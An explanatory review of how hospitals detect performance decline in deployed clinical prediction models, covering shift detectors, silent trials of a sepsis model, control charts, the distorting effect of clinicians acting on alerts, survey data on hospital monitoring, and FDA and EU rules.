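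*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a measure of input shift as "unsigned", meaning that it registers a new scanner or stain whether the change makes tumours harder to classify, easier, or neither. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly notes that measures of input drift correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

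*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed with two X-ray classifiers that a detector can raise an alarm over changes that don't affect a classifier's outputs. Each classifier condenses an image into 1,024 internal numbers and calculates its outputs as weighted sums of them. Some changes to the internal numbers cancel out in these sums. For example, if an output is 2a − b, adding 1 to a and 2 to b leaves it unchanged. The researchers made six changes of this kind, none of which altered the classifiers' outputs. A detector that monitored a summary of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while one that monitored the outputs raised none.

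The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, for example by changing the brightness, adding noise or blurring them. The detector on the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of tests, and the detector on the outputs in 52%. These rates don't show which alarms mattered, so the researchers also tested how well each signal predicted the harm, measured by the rise in the Brier score. Predicting the average harm every time gave a typical error of 0.0148. Using the change in the average predicted risk reduced the error to 0.0068, while using the signals from the internal numbers was no better than assuming the average.

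The order was reversed for losses in AUROC. The internal numbers predicted these losses best, and the average predicted risk did worse than assuming the average loss. This makes sense because a change in average risk need not affect how patients are ranked. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it most wants to detect before it chooses a detector.

Badea and colleagues disclose that they kept both classifiers despite AUROCs below the 0.75 minimum they had set in advance. Tests on two other networks, both above 0.75, also showed that a detector can raise an alarm about changes that leave every output the same. But the altered images were artificial, so the 97% and 52% are weak evidence of how often such alarms would occur in a hospital.

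When several hospitals share a model, pooling their data can hide a shift. If predicted risks rise at one hospital and fall at another, the overall average may not move. In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) simulated a group of centres using a model to predict how breast cancer will respond to treatment. Monitoring each centre separately improved the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, by 1.4% to 10.3% compared with central monitoring. The lead researchers work at Quibim, a medical imaging company, and the centres were simulated, so the result needs independent testing at real centres.

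### Looking for shifts that do harm

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) ask whether the old data still determine what the model should predict. Suppose a model was trained on patients under 60 and is now used on 85-year-olds. A second model could agree with it on every patient under 60 and contradict it on every 85-year-old, because nothing in the old data rules that out. If the new patients were also under 60, a second model that agreed with the first on the old patients could rarely contradict it on the new ones.

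Their test, the Detectron, works as follows:

1. Train a new model to agree with the original on the old data and to disagree with it on the sample of new patients.
2. Remove the patients on whom the two disagree, train another model on the rest, and repeat up to five times.
3. Count the share of new patients on whom at least one model disagreed with the original.
4. Do the same with many equally large samples of old patients that the original model has not seen.
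5. Raise an alarm if the share for the new patients is higher than in 95% of the old samples.

Training has to prioritize agreement on the old data, or the new models would disagree about every patient. With 20 new patients, each disagreement on a new patient gets 1/21 of the reward for an agreement on an old one, so disagreeing about all 20 adds less than agreeing about one more old patient.

A variant measures how divided the models' predictions are instead of counting disagreements. The table compares how often this variant and two of the earlier methods detected two real shifts in health data. Every method had a false alarm rate of 5%.

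| Shift and method | 10 new cases | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease data from several countries | | | |
| Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Domain classifier | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Tests on the model's outputs | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | | | |
| Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Domain classifier | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| Tests on the model's outputs | 16% | 38% | 87% |

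Detecting a shift with 20 patients instead of thousands would greatly help a small hospital. But the researchers chose datasets on which the original models had lost accuracy, so the results show that the Detectron detects harmful shifts, but not whether it also flags harmless ones. It might, because other models can disagree with the original model even when the original is right. For example, the original may happen to be right about 85-year-old patients even though its training data gave it no good basis for predictions about them.

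Another approach is to estimate the model's accuracy directly. The simplest way is to assume that its predicted probabilities are correct. Suppose four patients have predicted risks of 90%, 80%, 30% and 10%, and the model flags those above 50%. Under that assumption, it has a 90%, 80%, 70% and 90% chance of being right about them, so its expected accuracy is 82.5%. The reliability of this estimate depends on the model's calibration. In Perth, the old model's growing calibration error would have affected any estimate based on its predicted risks.

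One way to detect a shift is to train a second model to predict the original model's mistakes. Amoukou and colleagues did this in 2024, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Their method raises an alarm when the share of patients with a high predicted error grows. Badea and colleagues got a poor result when they tried a simplified version on their X-rays, but this was not a fair test because their error model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in the errors. Their attempt does show that predicting a model's mistakes can be harder than the original task.

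Newer methods also deal with the false alarms that come from daily testing. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's average error has risen too far above its pre-deployment level, and limits the chance of a false alarm as data keep arriving. An alarm from such a test would be more informative to a hospital than evidence that an input has changed.

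### Why concept shift can leave no trace in the inputs

Methods that use only inputs can't detect a change in outcomes when the inputs stay the same, and better statistics can't fix this. Suppose 200 patients a month come to an emergency department with the same kind of chest pain and similar vital signs. The hospital admits 100 of them, and its model correctly gives each a 50% chance of admission. Then an observation unit opens, and the hospital admits only 40. The patients' complaints and vital signs are the same as before, so the model still predicts 100 admissions.

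None of these methods can detect a shift that lies entirely in P(y | x), because none of them uses y. In such a shift, a test on any single input compares two samples from the same distribution, and so does MMD. The domain classifier does no better than chance, and the Detectron finds no more disagreement than before. The model's outputs depend only on the inputs, so their distribution doesn't change either, and an accuracy estimate based on them stays as high as before. Each detector would raise an alarm about as often as it does when there is no shift, and more data would not help.

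Ginsberg and colleagues say that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without outcomes. Strictly, a detector measures a change in P(x), which prevalence shift usually causes too. Separating the two requires further assumptions, and the detector can't show whether concept shift has also occurred.

Many real concept shifts come with visible changes. In Southampton, an alarm about the changed inputs could have prompted someone to check the predictions. But such signs are not guaranteed. In the mental-health simulation, the model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that ran without outcome data gave a reliable warning.

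A hospital can look up a few outcomes instead of waiting for all of them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest first checking the model's predictions for the patients whom the domain classifier most confidently classifies as new. In their experiments, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labelled cases than the full sample. The method works when the shift harms predictions for patients who look unfamiliar. In a pure concept shift, no patients look unfamiliar, so a random sample of recent patients would work just as well.

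## Checking performance at a new site and after deployment

Outcomes are easiest to interpret before anyone acts on a model's predictions, so a hospital should start collecting them before it switches the model on. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a letter in Nature Medicine, criticizes the use of tests at other sites as the de facto check before deployment and argues for repeated tests on local patients instead. The sepsis model supports this argument, since the cutoff score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems. Tests at other sites can still help a hospital decide which models to test locally.

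### A silent trial at Mass General Brigham

Mass General Brigham ran the sepsis study as a silent trial, or shadow test, before deciding whether to use the alerts.

Dutta and colleagues began by matching each of the model's inputs to a field in the local records. They entered room air where the oxygen field was blank and left other missing values blank. The oxygen rule is safe only if staff skip that field for patients who are not receiving supplemental oxygen.

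Checking a model at a new site sometimes shows that it won't work there. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* describes a model that predicts death within three months in patients with advanced cancer. The model relied on laboratory tests that the academic cancer centre performed but its network clinics seldom ordered, so the study had to leave out most predictions from the clinics.

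After fitting the sepsis model to past patients, Dutta and colleagues stored its scores for 24 weeks and compared them with the outcomes. A program identified the sepsis cases, and the researchers read 35 patient records to confirm that the program worked.

A threshold of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, and caught 82% of sepsis cases a median of 3.4 hours before onset. But 21% of all encounters reached that score, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals, and only about 29 of those involved sepsis. A higher threshold that caught 60% of cases had a positive predictive value of 20%, or about 100 flagged encounters a day, 21 of them with sepsis. The lower threshold therefore finds about eight more cases a day but requires about 150 more reviews. Balancing sensitivity against specificity gives a percentage point of each equal weight, although a point of specificity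 covers over 30 times as many patients here. A hospital would do better to start from how many reviews its nurses can manage.

The best threshold also varied between patient groups. For patients admitted from the emergency department, it was 18, which caught 69% of cases and flagged 36% of encounters.

Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUROC for each week and found no drift. A silent trial can't show whether patients would benefit from the alerts, because that depends on how staff respond to them.

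### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the outcome, so a busy hospital may still have little data on it. To detect a fall from an old sensitivity p₀ to a lower one p₁, a hospital needs about

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

cases. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, z_α is 1.645. With an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, z_β is 0.842. For a fall from 60% to 50%, the formula gives (0.806 + 0.421)² / 0.01, or 151 cases.

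At Mass General Brigham, each academic hospital averaged about 70 cases of sepsis a week under the Sepsis-3 definition, each community hospital about 20, and each of the two smallest hospitals about 2. The table shows how long each would take to collect enough cases.

| Sensitivity falls from 60% to | Cases needed | Academic hospital | Community hospital | Smallest hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
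| 40% | 38 | 4 days | 2 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 50% | 151 | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 71 weeks |
| 55% | 600 | 9 weeks | 30 weeks | over 5 years |

The formula assumes that the old sensitivity is known exactly, which is a further problem for the smallest hospitals because each had only about 51 cases in 24 weeks. If the model caught 60% of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%.

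Waiting for outcomes adds to these times. In the cancer study, news of deaths outside the hospital could take up to six months to arrive, and the recorded death rate rose by almost 1% in one month as reports came in. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model against an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This shortens the delay, but it would miss a change that affects only later deaths.

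### A control chart that counts missed cases

Weekly tests of a model's performance, like daily tests on its inputs, produce false alarms that add up. Control charts are designed for repeated checks, but they come from manufacturing. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes that data there are much more uniform than in a hospital.

One type, the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), adds up evidence from case to case. Suppose a model normally catches 60% of cases and the hospital wants to know if that falls to 40%. The chart's score starts at 0, rises by 1 for each missed case and falls by 1 for each caught case, but never goes below 0. The steps are the same size because a miss is 1.5 times as likely at the lower sensitivity and a catch is 1.5 times as likely at the higher one. The hospital investigates when the score reaches 10.

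In this invented run, the model gets worse after the tenth case (C means caught and M means missed):

| Cases | Results in order | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | C M C C M C M M C C | 0 |
| 11–20 | M C M M C M C M M C | 2 |
| 21–30 | M C M M C C M M C M | 4 |
| 31–40 | M M C M M C M M C M | 8 |
| 41–50 | C M M C M C M C C M | 8 |
| 51–52 | M M | 10, alarm |

In the first ten cases after the change, the model catches only four. That alone is weak evidence, because a model with a sensitivity of 60% would catch four or fewer about one time in six. The chart raises an alarm 42 cases after the change, which is about two weeks at a community hospital with 20 cases a week. The chart resets negative scores to 0 because a long run of good results would otherwise push the score far below 0 and delay the alarm.

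If the true sensitivity stays at 60%, this chart gives a false alarm every 800 cases on average. The chart takes about 110 cases to detect a fall to 50% and about 40 to detect a fall to 40%. The community hospital would have a false alarm about every 40 weeks. An academic hospital with 70 cases a week would have one every 11 weeks, but it could raise the limit from 10 to 13. False alarms would then be about 41 weeks apart, and the chart would still detect a fall to 50% in less than three weeks.

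One of the smallest hospitals would need a year to detect the same fall with a limit of 10. Lowering the limit to 6 would cut this to about 20 weeks, but would produce a false alarm about every 14 months. The hospital could also pool its cases with those of similar hospitals, but this could hide a problem that affects only one of them.

### When a useful alert looks false

The chart uses the recorded outcome to count each case as caught or missed. Once staff act on the alerts, that outcome partly depends on the model. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that a model should change what clinicians do, which in turn changes the data.

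Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without an alert. The model flags 60 of them, along with 90 patients who would have been fine. If treatment then prevents half of the flagged cases, the records look like this:

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Treatment prevents half of the flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 90 | 120 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 40 | 40 |
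| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 810 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns, and in the second its use has spared 30 patients. Yet its measured sensitivity has fallen by 17 percentage points, and the control chart would raise an alarm after about 50 recorded cases. Lenert and colleagues write that the more effective the model and the treatment are, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

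Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. In one simulation, the alerts raised the share of patients who received the treatment by 16 percentage points. The measured sensitivity was then about 40% below its true value, and the measured positive predictive value was about 65% below. The AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve also fell, although the model had not changed.

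Retraining a model after deployment could make things worse. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of falling blood pressure used to die. An alert now brings them early treatment, and 15% die. A model retrained on the new records would predict a 15% risk for these patients, which may be below the alert threshold. If staff have come to rely on the alert, these patients could miss the early treatment that lowered their death rate.

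*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated several versions of this problem with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, holding sensitivity at 90%. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% in specificity after one round of retraining. A new model for death lost 8% to 15% when it was trained on records in which staff had already been acting on a kidney-injury model, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

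The ranges are wide because the simulation varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the treatments worked, and hospitals seldom know either in advance. The simulation therefore shows that retraining can do harm, but not how often it does. Retraining clearly helped in Perth, but the researchers tested the updates on past records, so the retrained models could not have influenced the care those records describe.

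### When an alert helps to confirm itself

A sepsis alert can also make a model look better than it is, because it prompts staff to order a culture and antibiotics, which count as evidence of a suspected infection under Sepsis-3.

Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing because of dehydration. Without a sepsis alert, the doctor gives fluids and the record shows no sepsis. With an alert, the doctor also orders a culture and starts antibiotics as a precaution. The record then contains organ failure and a suspected infection, so the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. If a model raises 200 alerts, of which 40 are correct and another 20 become recorded cases in this way, the measured positive predictive value rises from 20% to 30%.

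At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the recorded rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years after the second version of the model went live. This is some evidence that alerts did not add many cases to the records. But these hospitals had already used alerts from the first version, so their earlier rates may also have included added cases. Alerts could also have prevented some cases while adding others to the records. At Mass General Brigham, the scores could neither prevent cases nor add them to the records, because staff never saw the scores.

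A pessimistic prediction can come true because doctors act on it. For example, a model might wrongly predict that a group of elderly patients will die even with intensive treatment, leading doctors to withhold it. If the patients then die, the prediction will look correct in the records, and the model's AUROC may stay high or even rise. A test that only compares predictions with outcomes cannot reveal this mistake.

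### Correcting for the effects of treatment

The most direct solution is to hide the predictions for a random group of patients and measure performance only in that group. Ansari and colleagues object that this is hard to justify ethically once the alerts are part of normal care, since patients without them may be at greater risk. The method is also slow. If a community hospital with 20 cases a week hid the alerts for a tenth of its patients, it would take about 76 weeks to collect the 151 cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%.

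A hospital could instead track whether patients do better after it introduces a model. But outcomes can improve because of the season or a new treatment, and they may not improve if staff ignore accurate alerts. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of death from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues caution that the study relied on billing codes and that staff may have started to recognize milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, and staff then begin to record another 50 patients with mild cases, who all survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% and the odds of death fall by 38%, although the number of deaths is the same.

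Lenert and colleagues recommend building treatments into the model. A simple way is to add treatment as an input, but this works only if treated and untreated patients are comparable after accounting for the model's other inputs. Ansari and colleagues think they rarely are. Doctors treat the patients they are most worried about, so the model may learn that treatment signals high risk, as Epic's first sepsis model did with antibiotics. The model would then raise the predicted risk of patients in whom treatment had prevented a bad outcome.

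Ansari and colleagues' own method estimates how many outcomes the model prevented and puts them back into the calculation. Write CE for the change in the overall outcome rate that the model caused:

CE = (effect on patients treated now × share treated now) − (effect on patients treated before × share treated before)

Suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points on average, and the share of patients treated rises from 5% to 20% after the model goes live. CE is then (−0.20 × 0.20) − (−0.20 × 0.05), or −0.03. This matches the earlier example, in which treatment prevented 30 outcomes among 1,000 patients. The corrected measures are

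positive predictive value = measured value − CE / share of patients flagged = 0.20 + 0.03 / 0.15 = 40%

sensitivity = 1 − missed cases per patient / (recorded outcome rate − CE) = 1 − 0.04 / 0.10 = 60%

Both match the model's true performance. In the researchers' simulations, the corrected estimates also stayed close to the true values.

The result is accurate only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is accurate. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered the risk by 10 points instead of 20, it would calculate a sensitivity of 53% and might conclude that a sound model had deteriorated. Estimating the effect from hospital records requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that all of these factors have been included. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient and that clinicians respond only to alerts, so it would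 need changes before it could monitor a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes. Ansari and colleagues have so far tested it only in simulations.

The rate of deterioration among patients without an alert needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts, because these patients have the same outcomes as before. In the example, 40 of 850 unflagged patients deteriorate (4.7%), whether or not treatment helps flagged patients. If sensitivity really fell to 50%, with the same number of false alarms, the rate would be 50 of 860 (5.8%). A hospital could track this rate on a control chart, although it would also rise if the outcome became more common.

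Some CUSUM charts try to account for treatment. According to Ansari and colleagues, one by Feng and colleagues became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more, which is when the bias is greatest. Another works only if the alerts introduce a treatment that the hospital did not use before. Both charts can detect a change but do not estimate its size.

Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients a prediction has affected, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* This record doesn't correct anything by itself, but without it a hospital can't tell which outcomes a model may have changed. Keeping the record from the start is also far easier than reconstructing it years later.

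### How many hospitals check their models

In a 2025 Health Affairs study based on a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, Nong and colleagues found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% said they had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US government, has newer results. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into their record systems. The table shows those hospitals' answers.

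| Share of hospitals that checked | Accuracy | Bias | Performance after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or most models, 2023 | 63% | 44% | not asked |
| All or most models, 2024 | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| At least some models, 2024 | 82% | 74% | 79% |

For 2023, Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals had checked the accuracy of at least some models, while Nong and colleagues report 61% from the same survey. Nong and colleagues probably counted only hospitals that had checked most or all of their models, since their two figures nearly match those in the first row.

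Monitoring after introduction is the check that would catch drift. If 71% of hospitals use models and 58% of those monitor all or most of them, about 41% of all hospitals do both. At another 18% of hospitals that use models, the respondent did not know whether the hospital monitored them at all. The survey records only that a check took place, so a hospital that looked at its alerts once could give the same answer as one with a weekly control chart. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, but hospitals that monitor their models may still have been more willing to reply.

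Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive models, and those that did were less likely to check them. In McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, Nong says that these hospitals often buy finished products, which may have been designed for very different patients. They also have the fewest cases, so even a small hospital that checks its models carefully might need more than a year to notice a problem.

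The systematic review *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* found that 66% of studies of sepsis models in use did not report how accurate the models were in practice. Of the three that did, one found an improvement and two found marked declines. Those declines could reflect real drift, successful treatment or both.

### What the law requires

Checking a model is partly the manufacturer's job. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. If the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes, such as retraining a model by an agreed method, without a new application each time. This removes a reason to leave an outdated model in place, but it doesn't show whether the new version works for a particular hospital's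 patients.

The European Union's AI Act emphasises monitoring more. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers will depend on hospitals for much of that data, because hospitals will hold it.

More detailed instructions are scarce. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of the literature, calls for more research and guidance on how to monitor performance in practice. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes retesting AI devices regularly, with longer intervals for devices whose results stay stable. The retests would keep patient data from manufacturers and the devices' code from hospitals. The institute also proposes monitoring some devices by clinical outcomes, which would need to account for outcomes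 the devices had helped prevent.
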